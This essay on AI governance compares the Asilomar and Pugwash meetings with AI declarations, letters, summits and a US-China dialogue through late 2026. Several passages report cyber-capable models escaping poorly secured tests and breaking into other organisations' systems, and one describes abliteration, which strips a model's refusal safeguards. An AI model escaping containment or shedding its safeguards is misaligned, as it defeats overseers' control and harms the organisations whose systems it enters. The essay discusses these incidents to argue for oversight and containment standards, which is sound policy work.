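Trust took years to build, and it was more valuable because in 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. The questions they influenced most were also largely technical. A physicist could speak with authority on whether a sealed instrument would detect an explosion or how an enemy would respond to a missile defence, and a colleague on the other side could check the reasoning.

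Finally, political leaders had to already want an agreement. Kennedy and Khrushchev did after the Cuban missile crisis, and so did Brezhnev by the early 1970s, when the Soviet arsenal had roughly caught up with the American one. In 1967 the intermediaries with Hanoi had excellent access to both governments, but neither side was ready to accept the other's terms.

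## Do the conditions that helped Asilomar and Pugwash hold for AI?

Only some of these conditions hold for AI. Frontier AI in 2026 is like nuclear weapons around 1960 in that few governments would have to agree, and training a new model takes a scarce material. But it lacks most of what made the Asilomar rules work. Private companies pay for the research and could lose a lot of money by slowing down, and many of the scientists who understand AI best work for them.

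| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1975 | Nuclear weapons, around 1960 | Frontier models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and kind of actors | A small number of laboratories, mostly in universities | Four governments | About twenty organisations, nearly all companies, that have trained a very large model; three to ten are at or near the frontier |
| Who pays for the work | Public funders, above all the NIH | Governments | Investors, parent companies and customers |
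| Money at stake | Little as yet: a patent application and hopes of new drugs | Huge military budgets, but no market to lose | Sales, share prices and the cost of the chips |
| Scarce material to watch | None that stays scarce, since bacteria copy plasmids | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips for training; nothing comparable for copying a finished model |
| Agreement among experts about the danger | Divided on its size, nearly united on precautions | Nearly complete on what the weapons do, much less on what to do about them | Divided on its size, kind and timing |
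| Whether anyone can detect a breach | Mostly through colleagues and rumour | Yes for most tests in the air, doubtful for small ones underground | Probably for large training runs, hardly for what goes into them |
| Whether participants can make their institutions comply | Largely, in their own laboratories | No, they can only advise | Chief executives can, employed scientists sometimes can, independent scientists cannot |

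The last column describes the development of new models. It leaves out people who run or modify a model they have downloaded, because there are far too many of them to invite to a meeting.

### Many firms, few governments

In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike. Governments controlled the bomb, but AI development is "diffuse, spanning tens of firms and countries". In 2023, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should concentrate on norms for responsible behaviour rather than try to lock the technology down.

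The claim about firms is roughly right. "Tens of countries" may be fair for AI in general but is too many for the largest models, which come mostly from the United States and China.

The number of parties an agreement needs also depends on whether companies or governments sign it. At most ten companies would cover the frontier of AI development. If governments sign and make their companies comply, the United States and China would cover most of it, much as two governments were enough for the treaty on missile defences. Klyman and Piliero accept part of this, since they estimate that the two countries control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

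But the two governments owned the missiles they were limiting in 1972, whereas the American government in 2026 would have to impose any agreement on private companies that might resist it. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. A government held responsible for an AI disaster would have a strong reason to supervise its developers.

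Their other main argument is that nuclear work has hard lines between peaceful and military uses, while AI has none. A country can run nuclear power stations without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade, but an AI system that helps chemists find a new drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, disputes this picture of nuclear history in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, an essay published by a research centre in Aachen. Röhrlich writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where to draw the line. Governments and experts had to negotiate it, and they adopted the safeguards that states would accept, which were not always the most reliable. For example, uranium officially counts as "highly enriched" when 20% of it is the isotope uranium-235,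 but its properties don't change abruptly at that level. Iran and Western governments argued for two decades about how much enrichment a peaceful programme needed.

Röhrlich is right, and her point removes one excuse for not trying to draw lines for AI. But drawing them would be harder than it was for uranium enrichment. Inspectors can measure enrichment, and 20% means the same today as it did in 1960, while negotiators would have to keep moving a line based on training compute.

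### What researchers have made of the comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, selected from the results by reading titles, abstracts and introductions, and found more in the reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded those that barely engaged with nuclear history or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing agreements to military uses of AI.

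The 43 works fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many note the same ways in which AI differs from earlier technologies, including that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private companies lead the work, that progress is fast, and that no event like Hiroshima has convinced everyone of the danger. Most works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the limits of the idea.

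Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the cases differ. Researchers can draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, learn from it to avoid plans like Baruch's that seem to lock in one country's lead, and use it to discuss ambitious proposals more easily.

Her selection rules probably favoured this result, because they would have excluded an author who rejected the comparison and recommended nothing. Her defence of the comparison also gives little support to a new Pugwash, since anyone proposing one needs evidence that the method would work again, not just a useful concept or warning. None of her four groups is about unofficial talks between scientists, though some of the works recommend relying on expert communities where formal verification is too difficult.

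In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a broader comparison published by the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) looked at nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He picked these four because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had handled them, and because they differ from one another. For each, he asked whether it was dangerous, whether it had both civilian and military uses, whether the field was hard to enter, and whether there were physical objects to control.

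His advice depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and reliant on objects inspectors can monitor, he would borrow from nuclear governance. If it poses little danger, he would leave most decisions to private bodies, as with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap, he prefers the model of genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific organisations help researchers agree on guidelines.

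As of late 2026, training a frontier model is expensive, but misusing a downloaded one can cost very little. Vermeer's framework therefore suggests that AI needs two kinds of governance at once, and the participants at a single meeting could hardly design both.

He rates genetic engineering as having had no military use at the time of Asilomar, but the Soviet Union was already trying to make weapons with it, which weakens his comparison. Asilomar dealt only with accidents, so it is an uncertain guide to a cheap and dangerous technology that people may misuse on purpose.

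Vermeer's account of encryption is probably more instructive. Until the 1970s, the government did almost all American work on encryption. When academics invented methods that anyone could use, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding for their research and warned that a scientific meeting would break the rules on arms exports. In 1979 it tried talking to universities instead. They agreed that the government had a legitimate interest in reviewing some research, and that the reviews should have limits.

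The agreement that officials and academics had negotiated lasted until encryption became commercially valuable. Banks, shops and hospitals came to need it, American software companies lost sales abroad because of export controls, and officials did not keep businesses involved in the decisions. The government dropped most of the controls within a few years of a critical report by the National Academies in 1996. Some products still contained flaws years later because their designers had built them to support a weakened export version. AI already has the kind of large commercial interests that ended this agreement.

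### Can experts agree on precautions if they disagree about the danger?

Vermeer expects a moratorium on AI research to fail unless experts first agree on the risks. He cites a March 2023 open letter that called for a pause on large AI experiments but was ignored by many of its signatories. He thinks the biologists of the 1970s succeeded partly because they broadly agreed that the risks were real.

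The biologists agreed less than this suggests. Berg recalled in 2004 that some scientists were certain the research was "flirting with disaster", while others thought it carried no risk at all, and there were few data to settle the matter. They could still agree on precautions, such as wearing laboratory coats and using weakened bacteria, because these were only a small burden even for a biologist who thought the danger imaginary.

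AI scientists may therefore not need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. But for a sceptic, accepting a long delay to a company's best model would be a much greater sacrifice than wearing a laboratory coat. Agreement is most likely on undemanding measures, such as reporting accidents, and least likely on a pause.

A narrow subject would also help. Vermeer notes that the first talks on recombinant DNA were about technical safety, while later talks on editing human embryos stalled partly over ethics. At an AI meeting, scientists from rival countries could discuss whether a given model can break into a well-defended network without help, because they could run the same test and argue about the result. They would make much less progress on how much work society should hand over to machines.

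Opinion may have changed since Vermeer and Hatz wrote. The scientists who called for a global oversight body in October 2026, and the company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, show that concern is common among people who know the field, although a petition doesn't show how many of their colleagues declined to sign.

### What would make a company comply?

The agreement reached at Asilomar was weakening before any official rules replaced it, even among academics in a field with hardly any products to sell. Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976, little more than a year after the conference, the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". He issued the NIH guidelines that June, before his staff had finished the environmental review the law required, partly because he thought waiting was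 riskier.

The NIH could enforce the guidelines through its grants, and other federal agencies soon imposed them on the researchers they funded. Officials concluded in 1977 that extending them to everyone else would require a new law, which Congress never passed. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that by 1981 most experts thought the danger had been exaggerated. That year, Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no punishments. The NIH's advisory committee relaxed many of the rules but voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

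A simple calculation shows why funding was such a strong lever. Leaving conscience and reputation aside, someone has a reason to obey a rule if

cost of obeying < chance of being caught × penalty

Suppose that breaking a rule would save a biologist four months, and that losing a grant would set the work back five years. Obeying is the better choice if the chance of being caught is more than 4/60, or about 7%, so the NIH did not need many inspectors.

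Suppose that a safety rule delays an AI company's new model by three months and costs it $1 billion in sales. California's law on frontier models allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which would not deter the company from breaking the rule even if it were certain to be caught. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models. That is about eleven days' sales, so a company might still make more money by breaking the rule and paying the fine. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, which is the only one of the three penalties that comes close to the loss of a grant.

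Breaches were hard to detect in the 1970s too, and the one in San Francisco came out only through rumours. Employees of AI companies can also talk, but a company can hide most of its work from outsiders, and a rival government will not rely on rumours.

Restraint that outsiders cannot check may even alarm them. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing research on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use it. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes how some refused and Szilard had no way to compel them. When papers on fission later became scarce, Soviet physicists took the silence as a sign that others were working on a weapon, and pressed their own government harder to act. An AI company that stops releasing models might look equally suspicious in Beijing or Washington, because outsiders could not tell whether it had paused or was racing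 ahead in secret.

### How independent are the scientists?

Chehadé wants his two dozen scientists to be free of the profit motive. This excludes many of the people who know most about frontier models, since they work for the companies that build them and usually receive part of their pay in shares. A strict rule that lowered the value of those shares by 10% would cost a researcher who holds $5 million of them $500,000. Few people, however honest, could ignore that entirely when voting on the rule.

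The biologists of 1975 had interests of their own. Cobb notes that scientists from Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle attended Asilomar. Roy Curtiss, a leading researcher in the field, warned the NIH at a public hearing that people might think the people who wrote the guidelines had a vested interest in them. According to Yi, Stanford's lawyers gave assurances that Cohen and Boyer would not profit personally from the patent on their method, but Boyer co-founded Genentech fourteen months after the conference.

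These interests were small compared with those in AI, and most still lay in the future. Berg thought the biologists had won the public's trust because they visibly acted against their own interest by delaying their experiments. He doubted that another Asilomar could settle later disputes, such as those over stem cells and genetically modified crops, partly because "economic self-interest" had become so strong.

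His explanation suggests a way to judge advice from scientists who own shares in the companies they work for. Their shares make a request for regulation more believable if the rule would slow their own employer, but are a good reason to doubt it if the rule would mainly burden smaller rivals, such as a licence that only rich companies can afford.

Scientists who have left the companies, as Hinton did, avoid most of this conflict, but they gradually lose touch with the work, and the closed developers have models that outsiders have never seen. A credible group would probably need both kinds of member. Company scientists would explain what is technically possible and declare their shares, and members without shares would decide what to recommend.

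### Could two dozen scientists bind the companies?

Two dozen seats would be enough for two people from each of ten companies and four outsiders. But while a biologist who ran a laboratory could make commitments for it, an independent scientist can never do so for an AI company, and a scientist who works there usually cannot either, because the chief executive and the board make that decision.

Employees have power if enough of them act together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed, and within days he was back. But they also had a financial interest in his return, because the crisis had put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk. Google's staff achieved something closer to restraint in 2018, when thousands of them protested against a contract to analyse drone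 footage for the US military and Google let it expire, though the contract was worth very little to the company. There is no comparable case of staff forcing a company to give up its most valuable product.

So scientists would need something to replace the NIH's grants. In 1976, Cohen told a meeting that Stanford would use its patent to make companies that licensed the method follow the NIH guidelines, but Yi finds little evidence that this controlled how anyone used the method. Nobody holds a patent that every AI developer needs. The nearest equivalent is the supply of chips, which the American government already controls for other purposes.

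Insurance is another candidate. Hatz describes a proposal to copy the law on nuclear accidents, which makes power station operators liable up to a limit and requires them to carry insurance. An insurer covering AI disasters would want to know what precautions a developer was taking, and could charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there has been no AI catastrophe. Governments had to agree to cover losses from the largest nuclear accidents, and they would probably have to do the same for AI.

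Access to heads of government is easier to replace than funding. The chief executives of the large AI companies already have such access, though they speak for their companies. The staff of the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart may be better placed to do what Wiesner and Doty did, since they test frontier models and work for governments. The two institutes have also worked together, for example to test Kimi K3. They lack a regular channel to people with similar knowledge and standing in Beijing.

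Appointing experts does not by itself give them access to governments. Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, describe the early years of the Global Partnership on AI, which had 29 member governments in 2023. Bryson was one of its first experts. Most experts had little contact with the governments that had nominated them. They spent the year on projects they had proposed themselves and sat in the audience at the first two annual meetings.

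Backovsky and Bryson would rather learn from the IAEA, which has political independence, legitimacy and its own laboratories. In 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although the American government insisted there was one. He was right, but the United States invaded anyway, which shows that even independent experts with excellent access cannot make governments act on their findings.

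### Which lessons carry over?

Asilomar's graded, provisional precautions suit AI well. Developers could agree on which safeguards a model needs once it passes a given test, and change the list as they learn more. They should also bring in an enforcer before the meeting, as the biologists did with the NIH, by getting a government to promise to apply the results.

Pugwash's slow work on trust is also relevant to AI, particularly for sharing safety technology. Klyman and Piliero cite permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American experts shared this technology with the Soviet Union because both countries were safer if both had it. Hatz summarises research by Jeffrey Ding suggesting that sharing more complex technology requires each side to reveal more about its own systems, which takes more trust. Methods for controlling AI models are likely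 to be complex, so scientists who have met for years could help more than those who meet once.

Rules about conduct may be easier to agree on than limits on the technology itself. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, which told their navies how to behave near each other and required them to warn of dangerous manoeuvres, but did not limit the number of ships. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar duty to give notice of dangerous AI incidents and large training runs. This would be a small burden on companies, and other governments could check at least the notices about training runs, since large data centres are hard to hide.

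The pause that biologists agreed to in 1974 relied on trust among colleagues, and that condition does not hold for AI. AI companies compete for customers, cannot see into one another's data centres and have much more to lose from a pause than the biologists did.

The timing also differs. Berg thought Asilomar succeeded partly because scientists had raised the problem and proposed a solution before lasting opposition could form. By 2026, AI companies, their investors and rival governments already had positions to defend.

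## What have meetings of this kind on AI produced so far?

Scientists, company staff and governments have met often since 2017 to agree on how to develop AI safely. They have produced more than a dozen declarations and open letters. Few of these contain commitments that anyone could clearly break, and hardly any have changed what a developer did. The two most practical results came from governments. One is a group of public institutes that test new models, which grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. The other is a planned channel for the United States and China to warn each other of serious AI incidents.

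Four questions help to compare these efforts. Did the people who would have to carry out the text take part? Is the text specific enough for an observer to tell when somebody has broken it? Did anybody behave differently afterwards? Did a government take it up? The Asilomar meeting of 1975 does well on all four. The Pugwash conferences wrote no rules, so the fairest question to ask of them is whether a government took up their work.

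### The 2017 principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks, brought more than 100 researchers, executives, lawyers and philosophers to Asilomar. They edited draft principles in small groups and then voted, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. Thousands of people later signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

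The 90% rule has the opposite fault to the 10% rule at the 2025 anniversary meeting. Eleven people in a room of 100 can remove a sentence, so the remaining sentences are either uncontroversial or vague enough for each side to read in its own way. One principle is that teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. Another is that systems able to improve themselves need strict safety and control measures, which almost everyone can accept because "strict" is left undefined.

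The right people took part, since several signatories went on to run companies that now compete at the frontier of AI. That makes the outcome more discouraging, because the participants had hoped to prevent such a race.

The nearest thing to a change in conduct was a promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI staff had been at Asilomar, but nobody has shown that the meeting inspired the promise, and the company is not known to have acted on the promise. California's legislature endorsed the 23 Asilomar principles the same year in a non-binding resolution. The state's binding law on frontier models followed seven years later.

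### Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest in method to the original Pugwash. They began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, an English country house, and continued in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing helped start them. Later participants include Geoffrey Hinton and Xue Lan, who chairs a committee of experts that advises the Chinese government on AI governance.

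These scientists have made more specific proposals than the 2017 group did. At Ditchley they asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which anyone with access to the accounts could check. No leading developer is known to have reached that share. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help, and that no system should be able to carry out, on its own, a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses.

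A developer has probably already crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, which concerns what a system can do, whether or not anybody uses it that way. OpenAI's Astra could surely cause serious losses, judging by the company's own account of its hacking ability. The scientists had drawn a clear line, but without developers' agreement. OpenAI had never accepted the Beijing red lines, so it broke no promise by releasing Astra.

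It is harder to say whether the dialogues have influenced governments. Chinese official guidance on AI safety now lists loss of human control as a risk, and the Chinese participants may have helped to put it there. But some of them advise their government independently of the dialogues and could have done this without them. Historians needed decades and access to Soviet archives to reach even a tentative view of Pugwash's influence in Moscow, so it is too early to judge firmly the influence of talks that began in 2023.

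### Three meetings about weapons

More than 100 experts met at Asilomar on 8–9 April 2026 for another conference, on AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the seven principles that followed. The conference's secretariat, rather than the experts themselves, adopted the principles based on the discussions, so they are weaker evidence of agreement than the show of hands in 1975 or the vote in 2017.

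Several of the seven principles are aspirations, such as making AI governance globally inclusive. Under the much firmer principle on nuclear weapons, AI must not initiate or authorise their use, and people must be able to overrule it even under severe time pressure. Civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any system that supports the decision. Berke and colleagues also want armed forces to deploy new surveillance and command systems only after someone has shown that these systems lower the risk of nuclear use. Their proposal doesn't specify who would have to show this or to whom, and governments keep such systems secret.

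Another principle is that developers should assess a model's new abilities before releasing it and support stronger oversight as the risks increase. This matters most for biological weapons, because someone who wants to make one might use a downloaded model.

Pugwash held a smaller workshop in Rome on 13 July, with 20 specialists from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry. Pugwash presents the workshop report as a range of views, not a consensus. The report concludes that future rules should cover the use of AI in weapons rather than all AI development.

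The workshop also found a weakness in the usual demand for a "human in the loop". If software selects the information, frames the options and leaves the officer two minutes to think, the officer's approval is only a formality. Practical measures that came up included better checks that an order is genuine, technical interlocks, limits on unannounced software updates, and agreements not to attack one another's nuclear command systems.

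The existing Pugwash differs from the one Chehadé wants in its subject. It has concentrated on weapons, the part of the problem where governments still own the dangerous hardware and its old method has the best chance. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a start-up's ability to rent 4,000 chips will not increase that number. Chehadé wanted safeguards for companies that develop general-purpose models, and most of the rules discussed in Rome would hardly affect those companies.

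The day after the workshop, a larger assembly opened at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. It brought together Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders, AI company representatives and AI workers, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. On 16 July the assembly launched the Rome Declaration, which contains six principles and rejects the idea that lasting security can rest on fear. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that more than a dozen laureates signed it. The declaration is a warning to the public from eminent people, so it is closer to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto than to a Pugwash conference.

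Several governments had already accepted the central rule of the April principles, that people must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France declared it in 2022, and President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it together in November 2024. By then, American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI in unofficial talks for about five years, and they may deserve some of the credit. But the experts who met in 2026 were repeating a promise that governments had already made. No government has yet taken up their additions on audits and software updates.

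### Open letters

The organisers of an open letter can collect hundreds of signatures in a few weeks, but they don't have to negotiate the wording with anyone who disagrees. In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that more than 200 people had signed, including ten Nobel prizewinners, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories wanted international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026.

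Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* noted that this letter, unlike earlier ones, called for binding international rules, and that the chief executives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had backed an earlier and vaguer statement about AI risk, had not endorsed it. The organisers left governments and scientists to decide where the lines should be, so the letter itself set none that a developer could break. Governments are almost certain to miss the deadline, since by early December 2026 they had not agreed on a single binding line.

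Company leaders had moved closer to such demands by the summer. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. A week earlier, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic had said that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible. *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from company staff, appeared on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building frontier models, and about 250 more signed later. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta's AI unit and Thinking Machines.

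This letter has more signatories who could act on it than any other text here, but they only asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing down and promised nothing themselves. An executive could sign it and start the company's largest training run the next day without contradicting it. The signatories might fairly answer that they wanted the tools because a promise to slow down alone would be worthless, but they could still have promised to use the tools once somebody had built them.

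In September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House on voluntary safety measures, with no formal enforcement. In a letter of 13 October, about 400 researchers from 34 countries wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The letter dealt with models that can carry out cyberattacks, several of which had escaped from poorly secured tests that year and got into other organisations' systems.

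The researchers asked for an international body to set standards for containment, the measures that keep an AI model inside its test environment, and to keep a register of serious failures. They wanted developers to report every security incident that involved a containment failure, and they wanted the reports to become public eventually. They also said developers should adopt strict standards immediately, without waiting for the new body, by keeping a new model off outside networks at first and accepting independent oversight.

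David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter and helped draft it, said it came out of conversations between AI and computer security researchers. Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, also reports that nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently suggested a broader body, a "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and collect incident reports. Bremmer and Suleyman had proposed a body with almost the same name three years earlier.

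This letter is closer to the 1975 conference than anything else scientists have written about AI. The subject is narrow and technical, the danger is an accident in the laboratory, and a careful developer could take the precautions fairly easily. An inspector could check whether a test machine has a route to the internet, but an academic can't shut down a machine at a company such as OpenAI.

### LeCun and Virkkunen

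Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He had already argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs that AI threatens human existence. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, had told Reuters four days before the letter appeared that the AI Act was sufficient to handle rogue AI systems.

LeCun's argument is reasonable against predictions of extinction, but it hardly counts against this proposal. If models escape because engineers have built poor test environments, the obvious remedy is common standards and a record of failures. Neither requires agreement about the risk of extinction. Airlines and regulators investigate crashes and share the findings without having to settle how dangerous aviation is.

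Virkkunen's view is the more serious challenge. The AI Act already obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can fine those who don't. An international body would need years to acquire such powers. But the Act has two gaps. It largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It also doesn't apply to developers who stay out of Europe. A new body could fill the first gap by setting rules for tests. It would probably struggle with the second, because a developer that avoids European law could avoid the new body too, unless its own government had joined.

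There is little sign that the letter changed what developers do. OpenAI's pause in September came before it.

### What the summits left behind

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. It committed them only to further discussion. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* suggested that governments at the next meeting concentrate on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, whose abilities were still unknown, and raise the threshold once such models had proved safe. The EU used the same threshold in its own law, but the summits never adopted one.

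The next meetings paid steadily less attention to catastrophic risk. Companies made their own safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

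The first summit did produce a lasting organisation. Britain turned a taskforce created earlier in 2023 into what is now the AI Security Institute, and the United States announced a counterpart the same week. Other countries founded their own institutes and formed a network with them. The leading American developers began to let the British and American institutes test some models before release, which no government body had done before. The summit clearly helped to change conduct, although Britain would probably have founded its institute anyway. It also commissioned an international report on AI safety, chaired by Bengio, which collects the evidence for governments much as the IPCC does for climate.

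The testing, the most useful result of four summits, still depends on the goodwill of the developers and the US government. The Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving the British institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026, as Reuters reported.

### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. They review the evidence once a year and may not tell governments what to do about it. Only two countries, including the United States, voted against appointing them.

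The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can take part, so it is better than any other forum at including countries that have no frontier developers but will live with the results. It is weakest on specificity because the General Assembly designed it to end in a summary by the chairs instead of negotiated commitments. The General Assembly also limited both bodies to civilian AI, which excludes the subject Pugwash chose in Rome. An annual report is also slow for a field in which the best model changes every few weeks.

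### From Helsinki and Oslo to Paris

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway tried a faster approach. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) appeared on 21 September with the names of 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and Spain and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not joined, but the call remained open to other leaders.

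Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them on video. It produced a declaration that cites the Finnish and Norwegian call as part of its groundwork. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four research or campaign groups. A copy published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. It also includes the word "verification" in its list of urgent priorities, while the Canadian copy does not.

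The three texts of that autumn covered much the same ground, and the scientists asked for the most.

| Subject | Leaders' call, September | Researchers' letter, October | Paris declaration, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory tests before release, with enough access for independent evaluators | Isolation from outside networks at first, with independent oversight | Independent evaluation of models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
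| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious ones | A report on every failure of containment, eventually public | Stronger use of existing arrangements; explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| International body | Explore creating one that can set standards, enable verification and convene states | Create one for containment and incident reports | No new body; more work through the existing network of institutes |

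In the September call, the leaders asked companies to develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing, though making testing mandatory is the leaders' own job. Most of them could propose such a law at home, and those in the EU already have one that covers part of what they asked for. They asked UN members only to explore the idea of an international institution. Still, this is the closest a large group of governments has come to supporting the kind of body that scientists want. Norway has promised some follow-up and will make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

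A few of the promises made in Paris are specific enough to check. Developers committed to having mechanisms that can shut down any model they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised secure channels for employees who want to report dangers without risking their jobs. The signatories also agreed to publish the less sensitive results of their safety tests in a standard format and to build a public collection of testing methods, though they set no date for either.

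The signatories were more cautious in their promises about open-weight models. They acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by *abliteration*, a technique that finds and deletes the internal signal that makes a model refuse requests. They promised only to recognise the problem and to preserve the benefits of open models while dealing with it.

CeSIA, which helped organise the call for red lines, complained that the declaration is too weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Neither Google nor Meta signed it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but neither his government nor China's signed. Of the eighteen organisations known to have trained a model with a trillion parameters or 10^25 FLOP, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral signed. No Chinese company signed.

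CeSIA's complaint is fair, but two of the three leading closed developers have now promised governments in writing that they can stop their own models. OpenAI had shown in September that it could. The promise is mainly useful for holding both companies to that standard later, when stopping may be more expensive.

### Washington and Beijing

The two governments that matter most for AI, those of the United States and China, have begun to talk directly. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the next meeting was due by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both the dialogue and the channel but omits "super intelligence",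 the White House's new term for AI.

Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War telephone link between Washington and Moscow. Everybody knew what a nuclear crisis was, but as Berkowitz notes, it is unclear which AI incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose. Suppose an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank's computers. The American government might want to warn Beijing before anyone mistook the break-in for a deliberate attack, but it might also hesitate because the warning would reveal what the model could do. Experts from both countries could work through such cases in advance, and unofficial talks would suit this work very well.

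Bessent, who had negotiated with Chinese officials about the channel, gave more detail before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct way to alert each other. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Their disagreement need not prevent an incident channel, since a warning between governments restricts no company, but it makes a joint limit on development look unlikely for now.

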